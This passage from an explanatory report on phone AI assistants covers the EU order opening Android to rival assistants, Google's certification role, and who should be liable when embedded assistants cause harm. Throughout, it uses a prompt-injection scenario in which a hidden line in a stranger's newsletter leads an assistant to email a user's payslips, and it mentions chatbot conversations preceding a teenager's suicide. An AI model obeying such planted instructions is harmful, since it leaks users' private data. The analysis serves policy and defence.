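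A modern classifier can read sentences, so it should do better than a list of websites, but it would still produce many false alarms because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a teenager in immediate danger, and a classifier on the phone catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 11 in 12 alarms would be false.

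Whether that is acceptable depends on what the phone does next. If it shows a helpline number, the 999 false alarms are a minor nuisance and the 90 correct ones may save somebody. If it blocks the conversation, it may cut off a frightened teenager from the only place they have admitted how they feel. Telling a parent could help some children and endanger others, as Apple's critics said of the notifications in 2021. Those decisions require context from weeks of earlier messages, which a companion app may have, and preferably a person to read them.

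## Should the platform decide which AI assistants are safe? The EU order on Android

A filter on the phone applies the same test to a picture or a sentence whichever company's software produced it. Apple and Google also decide which companies' assistants may read the screen, search the mailbox or press buttons in other apps. On Android, Google's own assistant, Gemini, has the fullest access. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access, but allowed it to have some of them checked for safety first. Google says the order endangers users, while critics say the checks let Google keep competitors out.

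### A duty to share, with an exception

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to let other companies' services use the same operating system and hardware features as their own services, free of charge and just as effectively. If Gemini can respond to "Hey Google" while the screen is off, a rival assistant must be able to do the same with its own wake phrase.

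The article also lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the integrity of the system, if it can justify them. It isn't clear which safety problems "integrity" covers. Suppose a rival assistant obeys the hidden line in the newsletter and emails the payslips to the stranger. Android has worked as designed, because the assistant had permission to send email. Google could do nothing about such an assistant if the exception is read narrowly, but a broad reading would let it use almost any safety concern to exclude a competitor.

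Google has had to comply with Article 6(7) since March 2024. The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026 to spell out what the duty means for AI, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final decision on 16 July. These proceedings can't end in a fine, because they clarify the duty and don't judge whether Google has broken it (European Commission, 2026).

### Eleven features

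The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists the features that rivals must be able to use. It puts Android's share of European mobile users at about 60% and says many of these features were available almost exclusively to Gemini.

| Group | Feature | What a rival could do with it | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invocation** | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses it and receive what is on the screen | No |
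| | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own phrase, even with the display off | No |
| **Context** | Centralised access to apps' data | Search data stored on the phone by many apps, if the apps and the user share it | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unasked, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Receive a live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
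| **Action** | Structured on-device integration | Use functions that other apps offer, including Gmail and Calendar | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operate an app's ordinary buttons in the background | Yes |
| | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or "do not disturb" | Yes |
| **Resources** | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano, on equal terms | No |
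| | On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It must let several assistants listen for their phrases at the same time by Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028. Rivals must get access on every manufacturer's Android devices, whether or not the user has made them the default assistant.

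Whenever Google's own services gain a new function within these features, rivals must get it too. This stops Google from always keeping ahead of rivals, but it also prevents Google from testing a risky new function on Gemini alone for a few months. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a blogger's commentary, predicts that new assistant features on Android will reach the EU late or never as a result. It also says Google could comply without opening anything to rivals by reducing Gemini in the EU to an ordinary app. Rivals would then be equal to Gemini but gain no new abilities.

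### How an assistant would qualify

For five of the eleven features, the "restricted features", Google may require an assistant to pass a safety assessment first. Google must publish draft terms for the assessment by 1 February 2027 and consult other companies and the Commission about them. It must publish the final terms and start taking applications by 1 May. Each applicant must get a decision within four weeks, so a company that applied on the first day would have its answer about two months before the deadline for opening the features.

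Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an article on a competition-law blog, quotes the requirements an applicant has to show it meets. The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what the user wants, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant withstands them. Google has to turn these requirements into criteria that are transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and it cannot add commercial conditions.

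The requirement for advanced reasoning does little for safety. A simple assistant that matches commands to a fixed list may be much harder to trick than one that reasons about everything it reads, but it might not qualify. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

Either Google or an outside "trusted certification authority" can do the certifying. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves these authorities, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears developers' appeals.

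Google describes its position as much weaker. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) write that an outside authority could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google. Both descriptions could be accurate if Google chooses the authorities but can't review their individual approvals. They are harder to reconcile on revocation, since Wolters Kluwer says Google has this power, while Kleidermacher and Liderman ask to keep it.

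Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. It adds that Play Protect, Google's existing tool for disabling harmful Android apps, has a record of flagging harmless ones.

Kleidermacher and Liderman report that Google must also let users bypass certification and grant a restricted feature, such as screen automation, to any app. Certification would then be a default, which makes it harder for Google to shut out a rival completely. But a scammer who can talk somebody into installing an app can probably also talk them through the bypass. How much protection remains will depend on how many warnings users must click through, and the decision forbids Google to add unnecessary friction.

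### What changed between April and July

The April draft gave Google far less control. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) says all apps were to have equal access, without more cumbersome settings. Apple (2026) quotes the draft's conditions for vetting in a May filing to the Commission.

| | April draft | July decision |
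|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Any app | Any app for six features; certified assistants for the other five, unless the user overrides this |
| Who does the vetting | Neutral third parties, who must treat Alphabet like everyone else | Google, or an authority that Google approves |
| Where vetting applies | Only to apps from the Google Play store | To the restricted features |
| Disputes | An independent mechanism | A body that Google appoints |
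| Main deadline | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Progress reports | Google supplies versions for publication of every report | Google supplies these for the final report on each feature, and for others only if the Commission asks |

The technical duties also became looser. The draft often required Google to open particular programming interfaces, the documented commands through which one program uses another. The final decision more often specifies what rivals must be able to do and leaves the method to Google. Wolters Kluwer points out that anybody can call a documented interface and see whether it works as promised. Checking whether a rival's assistant can do something as well as Gemini requires comparing the two in use, which takes more work and leaves more to argue about.

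### The platforms' case for keeping control

Kleidermacher and Liderman, who are in charge of security and privacy for Android, write that consumers expect Google and the phone's manufacturer to keep the device safe, and that other companies don't have the same reasons to do so. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity already run on Android inside the ordinary app sandbox. An AI company that wants deeper access can partner with a phone manufacturer, which vets it first.

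This argument has some merit. OpenAI would lose customers if ChatGPT leaked their mail, but it would bear little of the damage to Android's reputation, and an unknown firm would have even less to lose. But Google also has a reason to favour Gemini. Under the present arrangement, a rival needs a business deal with a manufacturer to get the deeper access, however safe its assistant is.

Kleidermacher and Liderman make a better argument about ambient data. The live feed from the microphone, camera and screen isn't a restricted feature, so Google can't require certification for it. They say malware authors want this kind of continuous, hidden access. Google may not have to allow hidden access, since the Commission says other companies' services must meet the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google's own. But a light showing that the microphone is on doesn't tell users whether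 the company receiving the audio is honest.

An app that receives a live view of the screen can see the payslips when the user opens them. It can also read the stranger's newsletter and use ordinary internet access to send out what it has seen. It would meet all three of Willison's conditions without using a restricted feature. The division between the two kinds of feature is odd here, because Google may vet an assistant that would use the screen's contents to make suggestions, but an assistant that fails the vetting can apparently ask the user for the live view instead.

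Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome outside testers as advisers but want Google and the manufacturers to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. They argue that these companies have the best information about current attacks and that standards for assistants are still immature. The European standards body ETSI published its basic security requirements for AI in December 2025, but they don't yet cover the dangers specific to software that acts for a user. Much of the post's other evidence is about fraud in general, such as the $442 billion that people lost to scams in a year. Most scams don't need an assistant with special access.

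Twelve outside specialists signed the post, but they endorse its call for more consultation with security experts, not each of Google's claims. Several work for firms that test or certify products, including DEKRA, SGS and TrustCB, and these firms might be paid for such work under the scheme.

Apple's filing criticizes the April draft for relying almost entirely on consent screens, and compares this to letting drivers decide whether their cars should have brakes. It cites a study in which 205 people decided what data AI agents could use. 90% granted more access than the task needed, and 78.2% agreed when an agent wrongly claimed to need certain data. These results fit the evidence from phone permissions. Apple adds that one person's consent can't cover everybody the decision affects, since a phone also contains other people's messages and photos.

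Apple is an interested party too. It is subject to the same article of the Act. The Android order doesn't bind it, but according to the filing, Apple would regard similar measures for the iPhone as unlawful. Some of its objections have not applied since July, when the Commission let Google vet assistants for the restricted features.

Apple is right that only the operating system can enforce limits on every app, but that is also a reason to limit the platform's own assistant. It doesn't mean the company that makes the operating system has to choose which assistants may compete with its own.

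Apple's alternative is a "trusted OS agent", an AI system inside the operating system that would carry out sensitive requests for rival assistants. If a user asked a rival assistant to send last month's payslips to their accountant, the assistant would pass the request to the agent. The agent would find the files and the address, check the action, ask for confirmation if necessary and send the email, so the rival would never need to read the mailbox. This would greatly reduce what an untrustworthy assistant could steal. But the agent would still read the stranger's newsletter, and it could follow the hidden line. The agent's abilities would also limit what rivals could do, and Apple or Google would receive requests from their rivals' customers.

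Google has appealed the order to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. Euronews covered the appeal on 29 September 2026 in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*. An appeal to that court doesn't by itself suspend the order.

### The case against Google's discretion

Timothy Nibeaudeau develops the Android app for Home Assistant, open software for controlling a home, and advised the Commission during the proceedings. In *A big win for Android interoperability*, Nibeaudeau (2026) argues that Google's restrictions have made users less safe. Many phones contain a low-power chip that can listen all day for a phrase. A small model on the chip does the first check inside an isolated process, which can't use the network or pass on any audio until it detects what may be the phrase. Android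 reserved this system for Google and the phone's manufacturer.

Nibeaudeau's team therefore ran its own listening model on the phone's main processor. Battery use rose from about 1% to 15%, and the app needed full access to the microphone at all times, so users had to trust it with the audio. They also had to replace Gemini with Home Assistant as their default assistant. The team has an obvious interest in the order, but its technical example is strong. Google's restriction still let an outside app listen all day and only kept it from using the safer method. The example also slightly weakens Google's warning about ambient data, because an app can already keep the microphone on if the user agrees, though the phone shows that it is on.

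Nibeaudeau also notes that Google's own services already use these capabilities without seeking outside approval. In *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who Controls* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) concedes more to Google. It accepts that the security concerns may be real but denies that they justify central control where less restrictive options exist.

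The economists' case for the order is about timing. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls the April draft "substantive and well-targeted" because it covers the access points that decide whether an assistant can function on a phone. The paper also notes that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, people may have settled on the assistant that came with their phone. The paper appeared two weeks before the final decision, so its praise doesn't cover Google's role in certification. But it already described the access as being for "qualifying" rivals, and few people on either side now argue for access without conditions.

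Wolters Kluwer objects that the restricted features are nearly the same as those that matter most to a competitor, because they let an assistant understand the user's situation and act on it. An uncertified rival could activate when called and run its own model, but it couldn't book a table unless the user overrode the restriction.

The criteria also leave Google a lot of discretion. No assistant resists every hidden instruction, so somebody has to decide what counts as "adequately hardened". In the Trajectory Labs tests of models with outside checks, a maximum attack success rate of 1% would have admitted Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's, and a maximum of 10% would have admitted both. Google could defend either limit on safety grounds while knowing which competitor it affected.

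Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission can supervise this. It uses a distinction from political science between "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders spot problems and complain, and "police patrol" oversight, in which the regulator searches for problems itself. Public reports and fixed interfaces would have allowed fire alarm oversight. With fewer reports and vaguer duties, the Commission will have to do more of the checking itself.

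The Commission had been much stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it specified under the same article how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' connected devices. It held that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit, and that trust is a subjective judgement that outsiders can't verify. It also said that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access and rejected both, leaving only integrity. Yet the Android decision lets Google set standards for privacy and security as well as integrity, and several of its conditions in effect test whether the developer is trustworthy.

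Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission regards assistants as a different kind of risk. That would be reasonable, since an assistant, unlike headphones, can email someone's payslips. But the earlier reasoning was about the meaning of the article, which is the same for both products. Apple could now ask for the discretion that Google received, and a rejected developer could cite the Apple decision against Google.

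According to MLex, Commission official Wezembeek had called the security objections a "non-argument" in June because the Act already allows companies to take the steps needed to protect their users. That is a fair answer to the claim that the law forbids safety measures, but it doesn't settle who decides which steps are needed.

### Separating safety from commercial interest

Certifying an assistant involves several jobs, and Google doesn't need to do all of them. Its knowledge of attacks is most useful for helping to write the test and for quickly stopping a dangerous assistant. The greatest worry about its commercial interest arises when Google grades a competitor's test or chooses who hears the appeal. The April draft assigned grading and disputes to independent bodies, but Apple could find no provision in it for emergency suspension. Combining the two versions would probably be better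 than using either alone.

Independent certifiers have interests too. If developers choose and pay their certifier, the most lenient one will attract the most business. If Google approves the certifiers, they may hesitate to pass an assistant that Google dislikes. The Commission or a national cybersecurity agency could approve them instead, and occasional retests by a second laboratory would expose a certifier that passes every assistant.

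Putting Gemini through the same test and publishing the results would also help. "Adequately hardened" could then mean at least as hard to trick as Gemini, a standard that fits a law about equal access. Google could raise that standard for others only by making Gemini harder to trick. If Gemini did badly, the standard would be low, so the test would also need an absolute minimum. Apple rejects equal vetting, arguing that the platform's operator is responsible for the whole system and that handing the job to outsiders "removes the referee from the pitch". But Android's operator, Google, also makes one of the competing assistants.

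A certificate, like an app-store review, shows only how the assistant behaved on the day it was tested. Retesting every version would catch later changes to the model, but each test would take four weeks, so rivals would release improvements a month after Gemini. Testing only major changes and letting the certifier run surprise checks on the rest would be less burdensome but would miss some problems.

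Another proposal is to match the vetting to the risk. Ashwini Rao, a founder of the security firm Eydle who signed Google's post, suggests judging separately how deep the access goes, how much data it covers and what kind of action it allows. The July decision does this only roughly. It treats structured integration as a single restricted feature, although this covers both creating a note and sending a message. With finer tiers, an uncertified assistant might be allowed to draft an email for the user to send, but would need a certificate to send it itself. Ambient data could have tiers too, with a light check for an app that uses the camera while it is open and a strict one for an app that listens in the background.

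More tiers would give Google and its rivals more boundaries to argue over, and a small team like Nibeaudeau's more paperwork. An action's risk is also hard to determine in advance, as Apple's tea timer example showed. Still, tiers would close the gap around the microphone and screen without requiring a full assessment for every harmless function.

Android can provide some protections without judging the company behind an assistant. Under the order, an outside assistant can listen for its wake phrase through the same isolated process as Google's, so the user doesn't have to trust it with hours of audio. Android could also require confirmation whenever any assistant, including Gemini, sends private files to a new address. Such rules can't favour a competitor if they apply to every assistant. But they don't protect data once it leaves the phone, so somebody still has to vet the company that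 receives it.

Vetting won't catch everything, and Apple asks in its filing whether the certifier, the developer or the platform would be accountable if an assistant passed an independent check and then harmed its user. Apple treats the uncertainty as a reason to leave approval with the platform. That would make accountability clearer only if the platform also accepted liability for the assistants it approved, and neither Apple nor Google offers to do so.

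## Who should pay when an embedded assistant causes harm?

When an approved assistant harms its user, the economics of law offers a starting point for deciding who should be accountable. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Some accidents would cost more to prevent than the harm they cause, so the law shouldn't aim to prevent them all. A simple way to get close to the lowest total is to charge the loss to the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That party will then compare the price of a precaution with the losses it would otherwise pay for, so a regulator doesn't have to.

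The least-cost avoider rule makes the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pay for it, regardless of blame. A phone's maker could be that party even when the mistake began in somebody else's model, because adding a question on the screen costs less than retraining the model.

It is harder to apply when two parties should both take care. A railway can put gates at a level crossing and drivers can slow down, and the cheapest arrangement may need both. If the railway has to pay for every wrecked car, drivers have less reason to slow down, and if drivers have to pay, the railway has less reason to build gates. Embedded assistants often pose this problem.

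### The payslips, with invented numbers

Suppose users give an assistant a million errands like the payslip one, and it sends 400 files to the wrong person. The model's provider could train the model further to resist hidden instructions, which costs €60,000 and stops 60% of the mistakes. The platform could add a confirmation that shows the address, which costs €40,000 and stops 70%. If the two safeguards fail independently, 12% of the mistakes (0.4 × 0.3), or 48 files, get past both.

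Total cost = cost of safeguards + (files still misdirected × harm per file)

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Files still misdirected | Total at €500 a file | Total at €2,000 a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 400 | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| Hardening the model | €60,000 | 160 | €140,000 | €380,000 |
| Confirmation by the system | €40,000 | 120 | €100,000 | €280,000 |
| Both, failing independently | €100,000 | 48 | €124,000 | €196,000 |
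| Both, failing mostly on the same cases | €100,000 | 100 | €150,000 | €300,000 |

If a file is worth €500, confirmation alone is cheapest. Hardening the model as well would save another 72 files, worth €36,000, but would cost €60,000. If a file is worth €2,000, those 72 files are worth €144,000, so using both is cheapest. Adding hardening saves money once a file is worth more than about €833 (€60,000 ÷ 72).

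In the last row, a plausible story about an accountant's move fools both the model and the user, so 25% of the files still go astray. Hardening then saves only 20 files that the confirmation would have missed. Even at €2,000 each, saving them doesn't cover the cost of hardening, so confirmation alone is again cheapest (€280,000 against €300,000).

The 70% may be much too high. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. If users caught wrong addresses at that rate, the total with confirmation would be about €213,000 at €500 a file. That is worse than doing nothing, and it would make the model's provider the least-cost avoider. People may do better with their own accountant's address than with a programming command. But confirmation has to stop at least half the mistakes to beat hardening at €500 a file, and nobody has published the share it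 stops for phone assistants. The table also leaves out users' time. At five seconds each, a million confirmations would take users nearly 1,400 hours, which no company has to pay for.

### Which rule leads to which result

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm even if it was careful. At €500 a file, a strictly liable platform would pay €200,000 if it did nothing and €100,000 if it added the confirmation, so it would choose the confirmation, which is the cheapest result overall. If the provider were strictly liable instead, it would harden the model, for a total of €140,000, unless it could pay the platform to add the confirmation.

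The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain cheaply will tend to reach the cheapest arrangement whichever of them the law holds liable. Apple and Google have a contract and could strike such a bargain, so for Siri the choice between holding Apple or Google liable may matter less than it seems. The choice matters more when a small firm builds an assistant on a model it downloaded. The firm and the model's developer may never have spoken, and users can't negotiate with either.

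At €2,000 a file, charging only the platform gives the provider no reason to spend €60,000 on hardening. The platform would be willing to pay for it, but would need a contract to do so. Splitting every loss equally would work at this price, because the provider's half of the €144,000 saving is €72,000, slightly more than hardening costs. But sharing a loss weakens each party's reason to prevent it, and at €1,000 a file an equal split would fail. Hardening would still be worthwhile overall because it would save €72,000, but the provider's half would be only €36,000.

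Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that care requires a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Over a million errands, *PL* is the harm the precaution would prevent. For hardening, *B* is €60,000 and *PL* is €144,000. For confirmation, *B* is €40,000 and *PL* is €224,000, since it would stop 112 of the 160 files that a hardened model still misdirects. Each company would therefore take its precaution to avoid being negligent. But 48 files would still be misdirected, and because neither company had been negligent, users would bear the whole €96,000 loss.

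Combining the two rules avoids this. The platform would pay the user for every misdirected file, so the user wouldn't have to find out which company failed. The platform could then recover money from a provider that had skipped reasonable hardening. The provider would harden its model to avoid that claim, and the platform would add the confirmation because it would pay for any losses it couldn't recover.

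When the two safeguards fail on the same cases, strict liability for the platform again leads it to use confirmation alone. A negligence rule would have the same result only if the court knew about the overlap. If the court assumed the safeguards failed independently, it would also require the hardening, wasting €20,000. The platform could estimate the overlap from its own records, which is a reason to make it pay first. But making it pay first also gives it an excuse to keep rival assistants out.

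### Can a model's provider be liable for another company's app?

One lawsuit came close to testing this question. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would support a claim, so the court did not decide whether Google was liable.

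According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing company policies on safety and fairness. They left and launched the startup, and Google later supplied it with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both founders.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google was a component manufacturer, a firm that supplies a part built into another firm's product. Florida law makes such a firm liable if the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the firm "substantially participated" in building the part into the product in a way that made the product defective.

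Garcia alleged that the model was defective because it seemed human, which led Sewell to read too much into what it wrote. She also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The judge said Google would not be liable if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But the judge thought Google's alleged role went well beyond that of a manufacturer in an earlier case, which had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn and wasn't liable as a participant in the car's design.

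The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had knowingly assisted the startup, because Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models and Google had tailored its services to the startup. The reasoning on negligence is thinner. A defendant owes a duty of care only if it can control the risk, and the judge held that "Defendants" could, without explaining what control Google had over an app that another company ran.

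Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that Character.AI counted as a product only for claims about the app's design, including its failure to check ages, its lack of a way to report problems and its characters' human mannerisms. Most of these concern missing safeguards, so a court could judge them without deciding what a chatbot may say. Apple's and Google's app stores had both carried Character.AI, which was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. But Garcia sued Google as a supplier of technology and didn't sue Apple.

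NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Sewell's family was among those who settled in January 2026, so no jury considered Google's role. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots. In one, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide at 36, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Google says Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. That case doesn't depend on the component theory, because Google makes both the app and the model.

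### Google's models inside Siri

Google's connection with Siri is easier to prove than its alleged connection with Character.AI, because Apple and Google announced it themselves. But the seat manufacturer had also worked with its customer. Apple did the later training, linked the models to the mailbox and controls the confirmations. If the defect is that Siri sends private files to an address it found in a stranger's email, Apple's integration seems to be the main cause.

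The other route is to show that the part itself was defective. Every language model is somewhat vulnerable to hidden instructions, so a plaintiff would probably need to find a particular weakness in Gemini and show that it remained after Apple's training. Nobody outside the two companies could do this without their test records. A ruling like the one in *Garcia* helps a plaintiff mainly by letting the case continue long enough to demand those records.

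The payslips' owner may not get even that far, because American product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses, such as a loan that a thief takes out in the user's name. A contract claim would probably recover little either, since Apple's software licence for the iPhone has long capped its damages at $250, except where the law requires more for injuries. So *Garcia* matters much more for cases about companion chatbots than for cases about misdirected files.

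### What the new European rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

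The new rules will therefore cover an iPhone that Apple first supplies in 2027. They won't cover one it supplied with iOS 27 in September, unless a later update changes the phone so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a defective part makes the whole product defective, the maker of the part and the maker of the product are both liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. This resembles the combined rule in the payslip example, except that the provider's liability is strict too.

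A component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product around it or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Google would presumably use this defence if Siri caused harm. On Android, it couldn't blame another company's assistant or operating system, although Samsung might be the phone's manufacturer.

The directive also extends liability beyond the sale. Manufacturers could previously defend themselves by showing that a defect didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They can no longer use that defence for software defects that arise while they still control the product, which includes being able to update it. Apple could be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to send one that the phone needed to stay safe. Google may have no such control over a foundation model that it has already supplied to Apple.

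Manufacturers can't reduce what they owe because a criminal wrote the hidden instruction. A court can reduce the award if the victim was careless, perhaps by approving the wrong address without reading it. Manufacturers may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that argument would be hard for Apple to make about prompt injection, because Apple teaches developers how to defend against such attacks. A better defence would be that users aren't entitled to expect a level of safety that nobody can yet provide.

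The biggest obstacle to a claim over the payslips is the kind of damage. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and the destruction or corruption of data. Financial loss and invasion of privacy don't qualify on their own. The thief copied the payslips without destroying anything, so the user would probably get nothing under the directive, while a family in the Setzers' position could claim. The user might have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but would have to show that a company had broken that law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

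App stores face little risk under these rules. A store can be liable if it leads an average buyer to think it supplied the app and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request.

The AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to take precautions against harm and creates no right to damages. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them, much as McDermid and colleagues recommended. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

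A company that retrains a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Apple might have exceeded that threshold with Siri, but its joint statement with Google doesn't include how much computing power any retraining used.

The Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must have written agreements with suppliers about information and technical access. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. An ordinary phone assistant isn't on the high-risk list. If a product breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety rules, a victim could have a stronger case in court, because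 the liability directive requires judges to presume a defect when the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

### App stores and AI developers under American law

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to pass two AI safety bills quickly.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives app stores a powerful defence. It shields technology companies from liability for what third parties post on their sites (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). Courts have often treated an app in a store much like a post on a website. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a customer lost money after downloading a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked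 the claims over Apple's decision to carry the app. Claims about Apple's own statements on safety could fall outside Section 230, but in that case they failed for other reasons.

Section 230's protection may not extend to the app stores' income. In a 2022 case about casino-style games, a federal judge in California held that the law covered the stores' hosting of the games but not their processing of players' payments. If other courts agree, Apple and Google could face more risk from the commission they earned on nudify apps than from listing the apps.

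Companies have much less protection for their own assistants, because Section 230 applies only to information that somebody else provided. When Siri writes an email, the words come from Apple's software, even if a stranger's hidden text influenced them. The two politicians who wrote the law have said it doesn't cover generative AI. So Google may be well protected if its store carries another company's dangerous chatbot, but have little protection if Gemini causes the harm.

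Plaintiffs have also avoided the shield by suing over design. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes a 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube defectively and failed to warn of the dangers. The case concerned the companies' conduct rather than users' posts. A plaintiff could try the same argument against an app store over its search suggestions, such as those that led the Tech Transparency Project's researchers to nudify apps.

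The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would go further than current law. It would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Making the developer pay makes sense in the payslip example only if hardening the model is the cheapest precaution, or if the developer can pay the platform to add a confirmation. It is unclear whether someone harmed by their own assistant would count as a third party, though a colleague whose salary appeared in the same email probably would. With Siri, a court might first have to decide whether the developer was Apple, Google or both.

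### The lobbying over lawsuits

Apple and Google have been most active on liability in the debate over laws that make app stores and phones check users' ages. In *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills*, McConvey (2026) reported in October that the two companies were trying to remove liability from the drafts. Much of the dispute is about whether families can sue or only a state's attorney general.

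| State law or bill | Who can bring a case | What a company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, law as amended in 2026 | Parents | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |
| California, law | Attorney general | $2,500 per affected child for negligence, $7,500 if intentional |
| Louisiana, law | Attorney general, after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem | Civil penalties |
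| Arizona, HB 2991 | Attorney general | Civil penalties |
| Arizona, rival bill | Families and the attorney general | Families: actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; the state: up to $75,000 per violation |

The details of a liability bill can matter a great deal to an app store. Under *HB 2991*, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, a store that tried in good faith to comply would be exempt from specified liabilities, and developers alone would be liable for correctly identifying whether the law covered their app. Under a rival bill, the House says, a court could also award punitive damages for an egregious violation.

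Critics of private lawsuits have a reasonable point about fixed awards. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Apps and Minors*, a law firm's guide, warns that Utah's $1,000 award might apply to each child who uses an app, or even to each use. If it applies to each child, a store that broke the rule for 100,000 children would owe $100 million, even if no child was harmed. ACT | The App Association's *The ABCs of Age Verification in the United States* (2026) adds that private suits would increase the liability of small development teams, which already must follow different rules in each state. The association gets much of its funding from Apple, according to Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025).

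In the payslip example, a fixed award can be too high. If a misdirected file does €500 of harm but a court always awards €1,000, a strictly liable platform will pay for hardening as well as confirmation, and the total cost rises from €100,000 to €124,000. But awards that only match the harm are too low if few victims sue. If one in ten does, each €500 file costs the platform €50 on average. Confirmation saves the platform money only when each file costs it more than about €143, so the platform would do nothing. Leaving enforcement to an attorney general could have the same effect unless the office brings many cases or wins large penalties, and the penalties would not usually go to the families.

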